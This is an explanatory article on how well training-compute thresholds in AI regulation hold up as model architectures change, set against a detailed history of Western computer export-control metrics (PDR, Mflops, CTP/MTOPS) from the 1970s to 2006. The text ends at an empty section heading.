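# How well compute thresholds in AI regulation survive changes in model architecture

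## What a compute threshold measures and how it can fail

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in a law or regulation. If training an AI model takes more operations than this, the model falls under extra rules. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. The developer of a model above the threshold may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or report serious incidents.

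Legislators want to regulate the models that could do large-scale harm, but nobody can measure that potential directly. They use training computation as a proxy because it is easy to measure. The proxy works only while computation and the potential for harm rise together, and researchers have established that link mostly for transformers, the type of model that has dominated the field since 2017. A model's structure, or architecture, determines what arithmetic it performs on each piece of input, and developers have begun to change it. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parts at a time, some carry a compressed memory through a text instead of looking back over it, and some run the same layers repeatedly. Any of these changes could weaken the link between training computation and the potential for harm.

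### Speed and total work

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged according to its architecture. To train a language model, a developer gives it text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers with a fractional part. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total over the whole run is the training compute.

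FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed rather than the total number of operations it performs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A slower chip takes longer to reach the same total.

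AI laws count the total number of operations used to train a model, because the model is what they regulate. Export controls on computers, from the Cold War onward, applied to machines and so limited their speed. The two measures are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed. The law firm WilmerHale confused them in *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describing training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second".

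### Six operations per parameter per token

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the usual estimate of training compute. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, each layer of the network multiplies the numbers that represent a token by a matrix of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so it accounts for 2 FLOP per token.

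The backward pass then works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. For every matrix it takes two more multiplications of the same size. One gives the correction for the parameters themselves. The other gives the correction for the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs in order to compute its own. At 2 FLOP each, the backward pass costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, and the whole comes to six:

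training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this estimate, often written 6ND, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it is still the standard one. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to a table of recent open models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a simple example because it is a dense transformer, which uses every parameter to process every token. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is almost four times the European threshold and well below 10²⁶. The main phase of training used up to 16,384 chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion FLOP/s. With all of those chips running at that speed without interruption, the full computation would take about 67 days.

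Hardware records offer a second way to count operations. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their rated speed and their utilization, the share of the rated speed that a real run achieves. Utilization is typically 30 to 50%, but outsiders usually have to guess it, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has the details.

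The 6ND formula leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer compares each token with earlier ones. This arithmetic involves no parameters and grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* shows that it adds a share roughly equal to the text length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384 and training texts of about 8,000 tokens, that is around 6%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with an itemized count for six transformers and found ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. Errors of this size hardly matter when legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart. But Epoch AI gives the one-to-two ratio of forward to backward work for "non-recurrent dense models", so the count needs to be rechecked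 for models that are recurrent or not dense.

### Scaling laws

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as they grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, or how badly they predicted unseen text. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was used efficiently, its exponent was about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by roughly 11%. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

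Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted losses from more than 400 models and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This corrected the advice from Kaplan's group, which had put most of any increase in compute into larger models. To test the finding, the team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly better across a wide range of tasks. So two transformers trained with about the same number of operations can differ in ability without any change in architecture.

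Developers also depart from the optimal ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models trained far past 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B is an extreme case. According to figures in *UberWeb*, it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 4,500 per parameter, using 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the 20-to-1 ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 120 billion parameters.

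Within one family of models trained with one recipe, though, compute predicts performance well enough to plan with. Before training its 405-billion-parameter model, Meta trained small models using at most 10²² FLOP and extrapolated from their results to predict the large model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. The Llama Team reports that the forecast was only slightly too low.

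### Why regulators chose compute, and for what

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to keep from others. Compute requires physical chips, which draw a lot of power, are housed in large buildings, and come from a supply chain with very few firms at its key steps. Sastry, Heim and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

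Heim and Koessler make the narrower case for the threshold. Training compute tracks capability, according to the scaling laws. It is easy to measure, since a developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or the hardware logs. Developers also know it early, because they estimate how long a run will take before booking tens of thousands of chips, so a duty can apply before training ends or even begins. Outsiders can check it too, because a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the design.

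The last of these points is so far mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to evade, since a developer who reduces training compute also reduces capability. They note that this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". A developer who finds a better architecture can reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than circumvention, and they expect it to be gradual. The distinction is fair when assigning blame, but it makes no difference to coverage, because the threshold does not cover a capable model trained with less compute, whatever its developer intended.

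They still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and think it should serve only as an initial filter. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and on others ability has appeared to jump. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They say crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer study, and the results of that study should decide which safeguards a model needs. They cite a precedent in EU law on online platforms, where reaching 45 million monthly users triggers a duty to assess systemic risks but does not determine what those risks are.

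Official bodies mostly agree. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that compute thresholds may work best as a cheap first screen, if governments use them at all. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and the best approach available for now, according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

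When the threshold is used as a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some testing and paperwork, after which the regulator can exempt the model from further requirements. A dangerous model below the threshold may never undergo more detailed tests, unless the law gives the regulator another way to designate it, as the AI Act does. New architectures matter mainly for this second kind of error.

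### Four questions for any such metric

A compute threshold can fail at several points. Asking the same questions reveals those points in both the old limits on machine speed and the current thresholds on total training compute.

1. Can regulators and developers still count the quantity in one agreed way? In 2024 Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method existed, and thought the details uncritical while training compute was growing about fourfold a year. EU guidelines have since accepted counts from either hardware or architecture within a 30% margin of error, PPC Land reports in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Disagreement over definitions can be far larger than that. Trinity Large, one of the models in the *UberWeb* table, stores 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion for any one token. Counting those 13 billion gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.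 Someone who put all 400 billion into the formula would get 4.1 × 10²⁵ and land on the other side of the European line. Here the lower figure is the right one, since idle parameters do no arithmetic, but the formula alone does not settle that.

2. Does the quantity still track what it stands for? Better methods steadily reduce the compute that a given ability requires. If the gain is the same for everybody, a regulator can follow it by lowering the number. A gain that belongs to one architecture is harder to handle, because a single total then corresponds to different levels of ability depending on the design, and no one number fits them all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) already cites the compute used in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, as an example of "how a proxy can go wrong".

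3. Can the work move to where nobody counts it? Computation also takes place after training, each time someone runs the model, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to it. The same paper lists four routes to frontier capability from below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on selected material), reusing components of existing models, expanding an existing model, and spending more computation at run time. Where the count should stop is disputed even within training. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining only, on the ground that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute.

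4. Does the line still separate the few from the many? A threshold is tolerable partly because it leaves most developers alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts it as an advantage that only a few companies could then carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million and for 10²⁶ at about $70 million, leaving out staff and experiments. They also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years on the chips used for AI. At that pace the $70 million run costs $7 million after about seven years. This failure can arrive while the count is still exact and still tracks ability. Raising the line would spare the newcomers, at the price of letting through models as capable as those it used to catch.

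## From processing data rate to MTOPS: Western computer controls up to 1991

Long before anyone regulated AI models by training compute, Western governments limited the speed of the computers that companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. They coordinated these limits through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. Its members, which came to include most of NATO and Japan, met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies to withhold. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on its lessons for today's controls on China, describes it as an informal "gentlemen's agreement". CoCom disbanded in 1994.

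Computers were on the lists because they help with designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and tracking submarines. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of the controls, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) write that until the mid-1980s an American company needed explicit approval to sell almost any computer to a communist country. They thought the policy had worked "beyond reasonable expectations" for the most powerful machines, with few known cases of covert acquisition. Galeev and Sastry are more critical in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. They list mainframes and supercomputers that smugglers got through, and point out that of CoCom's 17 members only the United States controlled the resale of goods after export. The metric determined which machines needed a licence, but no choice of metric would have prevented smuggling, which is a failure of enforcement.

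### The processing data rate

Through the 1970s and 1980s, one of the main criteria was the processing data rate (PDR), which measured a computer's speed in bits per second. Vivian Lawrence of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reviewed it for the Commerce Department. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989) explains that the definitions had by then evolved over 15 to 20 years.

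To find the PDR, an official took a weighted sum of the number of bits in an add or multiply instruction and the number of bits in the number it worked on, then divided this by the time the instruction took. The official did this once for fixed-point arithmetic (in practice, mostly whole numbers) and once for floating-point arithmetic, and the higher rate was the PDR. The official took the timing from the manufacturer's published figures for the fastest suitable instruction, assuming that the instruction and its data were already in the memory nearest the processor.

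If a machine had several processors that shared a main memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 0.75 of its rate. Processors that did not share memory each counted as a separate computer.

All this suited a computer with one processor that carried out one instruction at a time on one pair of numbers. By the late 1980s, many of the machines that mattered worked differently.

Vector machines, the classic supercomputers, apply a single instruction to a long list of numbers. Their arithmetic units are pipelined, so they start on the next pair of numbers before finishing the last, like an assembly line. Once the pipeline is full, a result can come out at every tick of the machine's clock, although each addition takes several ticks. The "execution time" of an addition therefore depends on how the start-up delay is counted. The Defense Department had drafted a handbook with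 six worked examples to settle such questions. One example spread the start-up delay over only a few operations. That choice was defensible, but so was assuming the fullest possible overlap between operations, as the handbook did elsewhere. Lawrence showed that this assumption would cut the execution time by 25%, which raises the machine's calculated speed by a third.

Some parallel machines fitted the PDR definition even less well. In one type, a control unit broadcasts each instruction to many simple processing elements, which apply it to data in their own memories. The definition required the instruction and the data to be in the same nearby memory, which Lawrence said "makes no sense" for these machines. It was also unclear whether the processing elements counted as processors.

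Under the rule for separate memories, a more powerful machine could be exported while a weaker one was barred. Lawrence illustrated this with the 1987 limits for sales to China, since revised. A computer could qualify if it stayed within 100 million bits per second and 134.5 million bits of memory, or within 155 million bits per second and 72 million bits of memory. Lawrence imagined a machine with 16 processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and each with 8 million bits of its own memory. Because the processors shared no memory, the machine's rating was 88 million, and its memory came to 128 million bits, so it could be exported. A second machine had two of the same processors and a shared memory of 80 million bits. Its rating was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million, over the speed limit in the first pair, and its memory was over the limit in the second. It was therefore barred, although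 it had one-eighth as many processors as the first machine. Regulators could have caught this by adding up all the rates in a sale, but they did not do so in every case.

The definitions also did not make clear whether registers counted as main memory. Many fast microprocessors kept the numbers they were working on in registers, which are small stores inside the processor. Lawrence warned that if registers did not count, a machine that relied on them instead of a cache could be rated below its real ability. The handbook included registers in one example and left them out in another. The PDR calculation also used the shortest numbers a machine could handle, with minimums of 16 bits for fixed-point and 30 bits for floating-point work, although much scientific computing needs longer ones.

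Lawrence concluded that the definitions did not appear to give a meaningful result for some commonly used architectures. Among other things, the report recommended that officials write down the purpose of each definition. Without a stated purpose, nobody could say how a rule should apply to a design its drafters had not foreseen.

### Limits in megaflops

A separate arrangement covered the fastest machines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, agreed to control their export jointly. According to Goodman and colleagues, the two countries worked from a list of about ten named models and added new ones that exceeded 100 megaflops (Mflops), or 100 million floating-point operations per second. In December 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a published limit of 160 Mflops, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the 1970s.

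This unit was easier to interpret than the PDR, but the threshold set in it soon became outdated. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) cited projections that desktop computers would pass 100 Mflops that year. The number of sites for officials to police would then rise from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The subpanel called for serious consideration of a relative threshold that would cover a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines. Controls on less powerful equipment were already failing. In 1988 a National Research Council panel had found the curbs on many components and systems "virtually unenforceable", the Associated Press (1988) reported.

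The 100 Mflops limit would have covered desktops however accurate the formula, because ordinary machines were becoming as fast as the old supercomputers. The PDR's trouble with vector and parallel designs, however, was a fault in the measure itself. Officials could repair it either by running test programs on the machines or by writing a more detailed formula.

### The proposal to use benchmarks

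In April 1988 a committee of computing specialists, most of them from NASA and the national laboratories, met to consider the first option. Their report for the Commerce Department, *Benchmarks to Supplant Export "FPDR" Calculations* (Bailey, Brooks and colleagues, 1988), proposed replacing the FPDR, the floating-point part of the PDR, with four benchmarks, or standard test programs. One solved a system of 1,000 linear equations and measured something close to a machine's peak speed. The other three tested arithmetic on lists of numbers, arithmetic on single numbers and logical operations on strings of bits.

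Each benchmark was to have its own export limit. The committee saw no sense in combining the scores because the right weights depend on the buyer's software, which a licensing officer seldom knows.

The committee also thought that an export test should assume the worst case, in which a foreign buyer chooses a machine that suits its purpose and writes software to match. For three of the four benchmarks, it therefore proposed scoring a parallel machine by multiplying the speed of one processor by the number of processors, with no deduction for the time they spend waiting for each other. The members admitted that this would be unacceptable in everyday evaluation, and two of them were uneasy about using it for export tests. The committee had no proposal for machines that broadcast one instruction to a large array of processors, and recommended a special study.

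### How CTP worked

In June 1990 CoCom chose the detailed formula, composite theoretical performance (CTP), which is measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1991 the United States and Japan replaced their list of named models with a limit of 195 MTOPS, as Goodman and colleagues recount. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), the Commerce Department's licensing office, later raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS. A later edition of *Category 4*, the chapter on computers in the US list of controlled exports, sets out the full calculation, which has three steps.

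The first is to find a rate, R, for each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit. One chip may contain several. If t is the time in microseconds for a floating-point addition or multiplication, whichever is faster, then

R = 1 / t

For fixed-point addition the rate is 1 / (3t), so adding whole numbers counts a third as much as a floating-point addition taking the same time. The rules settled several questions that had troubled Lawrence. For a pipelined unit, t is the interval between results once the pipeline is full. The rules use the timing of register-to-register operations, and use slower timings through memory only if the machine has no register-to-register operations. If a unit performs several identical operations in one clock cycle, t is the cycle time divided by the number of operations. An adder and a multiplier that work in the same cycle count as two elements.

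The second step adjusts for word length, WL, the number of bits in each number:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

theoretical performance (TP) = R × L

L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits and 1/2 at 16 bits, so halving the length of the numbers lowers a machine's rating by at most a third. If a machine can handle several lengths, the rating uses the one that gives the highest TP.

For example, a processor with a 40 MHz clock and one arithmetic unit that completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle has an R of 1 / 0.025 = 40, because each cycle lasts 0.025 microseconds. L is 1 for 64-bit operations, so the processor rates 40 MTOPS, the same as its peak in Mflops. If the unit can also do two 32-bit operations per cycle, R at that length is 80 and L is 2/3, which raises the rating to about 53 MTOPS. A raw count of operations would have doubled to 80.

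The third step combines the elements. They are ranked from fastest to slowest, and every one after the first is multiplied by a coefficient, C:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

When the elements share memory, C is normally 0.75, as it was under the PDR. Six of the 40-MTOPS processors sharing memory are therefore rated at 40 + 5 × 30 = 190 MTOPS, just within the 1991 limit, and adding a seventh puts the machine over the limit.

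When the elements have separate memories, C depends on how many there are and how fast they can exchange data. It starts at 0.75 for elements 2 to 32, then drops to 0.60 up to element 64, 0.45 up to element 256 and 0.30 after that. Each of these is multiplied by a factor k, which is the total data rate of an element's channels divided by 20 megabytes per second, with a maximum of 1. (Elements 2 to 12 escape this factor if they rate more than 50 MTOPS each.)

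For a parallel example, take 64 of the same processors with separate memories and channels of 10 megabytes per second, so that k is 0.5. The first processor contributes 40. The next 31 contribute 40 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 15 each, or 465 together, and the last 32 contribute 40 × 0.60 × 0.5 = 12 each, or 384. The total is 889 MTOPS. Other ways of connecting the same processors give very different ratings:

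| How the 64 processors connect | Raw peak (Mflops) | CTP (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | 2,560 | 1,930 |
| Separate memories, channels of 20 megabytes per second or more | 2,560 | 1,738 |
| Separate memories, channels of 10 megabytes per second | 2,560 | 889 |
| Separate computers on an ordinary local network | 2,560 | 40 each, not added together |

CTP closed the gap that had let Lawrence's 16-processor machine through. The rating of a purpose-built parallel computer now had to combine the performance of its processors, even if they did not share memory. Computers connected by an ordinary local network were still not added together.

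### Bell's objections and the case for a theoretical figure

Gordon Bell, chief scientist of the computer maker Stardent, attacked CTP in a May 1991 trade press column, *If you like pointless exercises*, calling it "a bureaucrat's delight". Bell argued that CTP had no physical meaning because no machine could ever achieve it in operation. He said it also bore no relation to performance on any actual program, so it would overrate or underrate real computers at random. A machine that performed quick logical operations on 16-bit data could receive the same rating as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

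The formula supports that last complaint. For a simple logic unit R is 1 / (3t), and at 16 bits L is 1/2, so each operation counts one sixth as much as a 64-bit multiplication. A device that performs 240 million such operations per second rates 40 MTOPS, the same as the processor in the example above. It may be useless for simulating an explosion but could be quite useful for breaking codes. A licensing officer cannot tell from a single number which use a buyer has in mind, and the 1988 committee had wanted separate limits for that reason.

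Bell preferred the old PDR, if the government insisted on one number, because it nearly matched the peak speed that manufacturers advertised and an experiment could confirm it. That description fits the Mflops limits on supercomputers much better than it fits the PDR, the bit rate that Lawrence had examined, which included the length of instructions and favoured short numbers. But Bell's point about verification is a good one. If a seller and an official disagreed about a CTP rating, they could argue over the inputs but could not settle the matter by running the machine.

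Bell also saw that buyers could get around the limit. Instead of one supercomputer performing a few billion operations per second, they could buy the same capacity as boxes of 50 to 100 Mflops, each below the control line. The last row of the table shows how the rules allowed this. The gap was hard to close, since adding up the machines on every local network would have made a large office's computers count as a supercomputer. It mattered most for work that splits into independent pieces, because separate boxes run poorly when they must constantly exchange data.

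Bell suggested using one or two established benchmarks, chosen according to what the government wanted to control, and letting the threshold change over time. This would have tied the rating to a machine's measured performance, but it would have required a working machine to test. Benchmark scores also depend on how well the software is tuned, and a company that wants an export licence has good reason not to tune it. The 1988 committee had foreseen part of this problem and recommended testing by independent laboratories and publication of the results.

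A theoretical figure avoids these difficulties. An exporter can calculate CTP from the specification before selling or even building a machine, and an official can check the calculation on paper. *Category 4* uses the shortest execution time that the manufacturer certifies, and if a manual or brochure describes units as working simultaneously, the calculation assumes that they do. These rules make it hard for a company to declare a lower speed to the government than it advertises to customers.

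The committee's worst-case reasoning also supports a theoretical figure, since a skilled buyer may come close to the peak. But CTP followed that reasoning only partly, because its discounts reflected a judgement about typical software, which the committee had advised against. On a problem that splits perfectly, the 64 processors with slow channels could approach 2,560 Mflops, nearly three times their rating of 889.

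A raw total of training operations includes no such judgements. It has less need of a discount for connections, because it counts the operations a developer actually carries out, and slow links between chips lengthen a training run without changing that number. But a raw total counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 64-bit numbers, whereas CTP's word-length factor would give the 8-bit operation 5/12 of the weight. The drafters of CTP had to choose that weight, along with the 20 megabytes per second and the steps at 32, 64 and 256 elements, and each choice suited the machines of its time. In 2006 US officials replaced the formula with adjusted peak performance because, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP had been "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology".

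## How the MTOPS limits were overtaken, 1991 to 2006

The first MTOPS limit, 195 in June 1991, was out of date within two years. Goodman and colleagues recount that when President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company's workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers) now exceeded it. The administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS. Japan, the other party to the supercomputer agreement, protested and would accept no more than 1,500, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006). The 1,500 limit took effect in February 1994.

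Two years later the government sorted countries into four tiers. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes them. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed one from 2,000.

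The table below gives the general limit for supercomputers up to 1994 and the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 after that, alongside the ratings of machines on open sale at about the same time. Several entries are based on Commerce Department rules and notices: the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), a later rule from the same bureau (2000), and a notice from the bureau under its new name, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2003).

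| In force from | Limit (MTOPS) | Machines on open sale (MTOPS) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Early 1993: workstations above 195 | Goodman and colleagues |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Mid-1995: multiprocessor workstations, about 4,200 | Goodman and colleagues |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 1997 (forecast): multiprocessor workstations, about 7,600 | GAO; Goodman and colleagues |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | | Bureau of Export Administration; McLoughlin and Fergusson |
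| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | August 2000: fastest mass-market processor, 3,000 to 4,000 | McLoughlin and Fergusson; GAO |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Autumn 2000 (forecast): one processor, 6,100; a computer with four, about 24,000 | Bureau of Export Administration; GAO |
| March 2001 | 85,000 | Early 2001 (forecast): a computer with eight processors, 26,000 | Bureau of Export Administration; GAO |
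| March 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium processor, 6,500; a server with 32 processors, 190,000 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| December 2003 | 190,000, now for all but embargoed countries | 2004: new desktop computers, 6,000 to 12,000 | Bureau of Industry and Security; McLoughlin and Fergusson |

From June 1991 to March 2002 the limit rose by a factor of 974, which is about 90% a year on average, or a doubling every 13 months. The comparison is rough, since the early limits defined a supercomputer and the later ones applied to one group of countries. From January 1996, when the limit was 7,000 MTOPS, it grew by about 70% a year on average. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, and then five increases in 31 months multiplied it by 27.

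### Processors, empty slots and clusters

Classic supercomputers used custom-designed processors. In the 1990s, workstation makers began putting several mass-market microprocessors into one machine with a shared memory. Goodman and colleagues estimated that the performance of these multiprocessor machines grew a hundredfold in the three years after they came into general use. Manufacturers sold many of them through resellers, so no single company knew where they all went.

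By 2000, officials were basing the limit more or less directly on manufacturers' plans. They expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so they chose a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO. The 2002 limit matched the rating of one popular product, a 32-processor server.

A buyer could also buy a computer below the limit and upgrade it past the limit later. GAO gives the example of a computer with slots for four processors that is sold with only one. It would probably need no licence, and neither would the processors the owner later added to the empty slots. The main obstacle was price. In March 1994, according to Goodman and colleagues, Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for its PowerChallenge with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. The owner of another machine, Cray's CS6400, could add processors without switching it off.

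The rule of October 2000 required a licence for parts that would take an existing machine past the limit, but only if the exporter knew they would be used that way. A dealer selling individual processors would seldom know this. GAO's experts suggested rating every computer at the highest performance it could reach with all its slots full. This would have covered upgrades but not clusters.

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers linked by a network and software to work as a single parallel machine. The Cox committee, a US House select committee that investigated technology transfer to China, described the method in its 1999 report. A switch cost about $2,000, an interface card $1,500 and a cable $100. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that in a large system the network added only 10% to the cost of the computers. In April 1998, Los Alamos National Laboratory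 built its Avalon cluster from 70 commodity processors in four days for $150,000. It was rated at 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times what a civilian buyer in China could import without a licence at the time.

Goodman and colleagues estimated that the network linking a cluster's processors was ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters therefore did well on tasks such as image analysis, but badly on weather prediction and on the large sparse systems of equations common in engineering. Officials at Los Alamos also told GAO that clusters are harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand.

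The Cox committee's figures allow a rough correction for this. Programs tuned for a Cray vector machine reached 80 to 90% of its peak speed, while programs on parallel computers typically reached 10 to 20%. If Avalon also reached 10 to 20%, it delivered about as much as a Cray-type machine rated at 4,500 to 9,000 MTOPS. Even with this correction, a $150,000 cluster did roughly the work of a vector machine at the 7,000 MTOPS limit, at least on problems that suited it.

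### A test with two bounds

The limit of 7,000 MTOPS came from the 1995 Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned to provide a better basis for choosing a limit. The study assumes that some problems of great importance to national security need high-performance computers, that some hostile or worrying countries have the skill to pursue those problems, and that the computers have features that let governments control them. If either of the first two assumptions is false, there is no reason for a limit, and if the third is false, a limit cannot work.

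The premises translate into a range. The limit has to lie above whatever the countries of concern can get anyway and below what the feared applications need:

lower bound = the faster of (a) the best uncontrollable machine on the market and (b) the best machine those countries already have

upper bound = the smallest requirement among the applications that lie above the lower bound

A threshold below the lower bound burdens exporters without stopping anyone from getting the computing power. If the threshold is above the upper bound, it allows exports powerful enough for at least one important application that the policy could still have prevented. If no important application needs more computing power than the lower bound, no threshold is right.

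The same test works for training compute. The lower bound is the amount that many developers can afford, and the upper bound is the smallest amount that will produce a dangerous model.

The lower bound depended on which machines were uncontrollable. The study judged this by a machine's size, its age, how easily an owner could expand it, how many units were in use, who sold them and what the cheapest version cost. These are matters of degree, and companies' estimates of how many installations they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study settled on the strongest multiprocessor workstations, such as the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge, in their largest configurations. It assumed that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market has formed. Machines from Russia, China and India did not matter, because Western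 workstations had overtaken them.

This gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The study projected that it would reach about 7,500 in late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It largely left out clusters, because a cluster is less useful than an integrated machine with the same rating. That is reasonable for weather models, but it made the lower bound too low for any application that a cluster can run.

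The upper bound took more work. A Defense Department database described about 700 applications, but it mostly listed the computers people were using or hoped to buy. To find the least powerful machine that would still do each job, the researchers had to interview the engineers, and with about three months for the whole study, they could do this for only a small fraction of the applications. They then looked up the rating of the machine each engineer named. Deadlines often determined the answer, because a computer that needs a week to break a code is little use if the message matters for only a day.

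One group of applications, including the design of acoustic sensors and the processing of certain radar images, started at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. So in mid-1995 the usable range ran from roughly 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. Most of the applications fell below that range, and many research and design tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. The study concluded that nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, could no longer justify them.

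Both ends of the range were moving. The lower bound rose with each new generation of processors, while the computing power that any given application required drifted down as programmers found better algorithms. Algorithmic progress similarly lowers the training compute that a given AI ability requires. New and more demanding applications could appear at the top of the range, but nobody could count on that. The authors therefore wanted a review at least once a year.

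By the study's own figures, the policy that followed was faulty from the start. The limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers was at the top of the study's range and, by its estimate, would last until the end of 1996 or early 1997. It stayed in place until August 1999. The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was less than half the range's lower bound, so a determined army could get around it by buying an ordinary workstation through a dealer.

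GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) argued that the study had no good evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and that it had not examined how countries of concern would use them. The first criticism has some force, since the two-year rule was a judgement. The authors themselves thought that some models might escape control after only one year, which would have made the lower bound higher. The second criticism identifies a real gap, but the authors were not well placed to fill it. For their follow-up study, they asked the US security agencies which countries could use such computers productively, and for what purposes, and received few answers. That study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". The authors had trouble naming applications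 that satisfied all three premises at once.

### The 180-day wait

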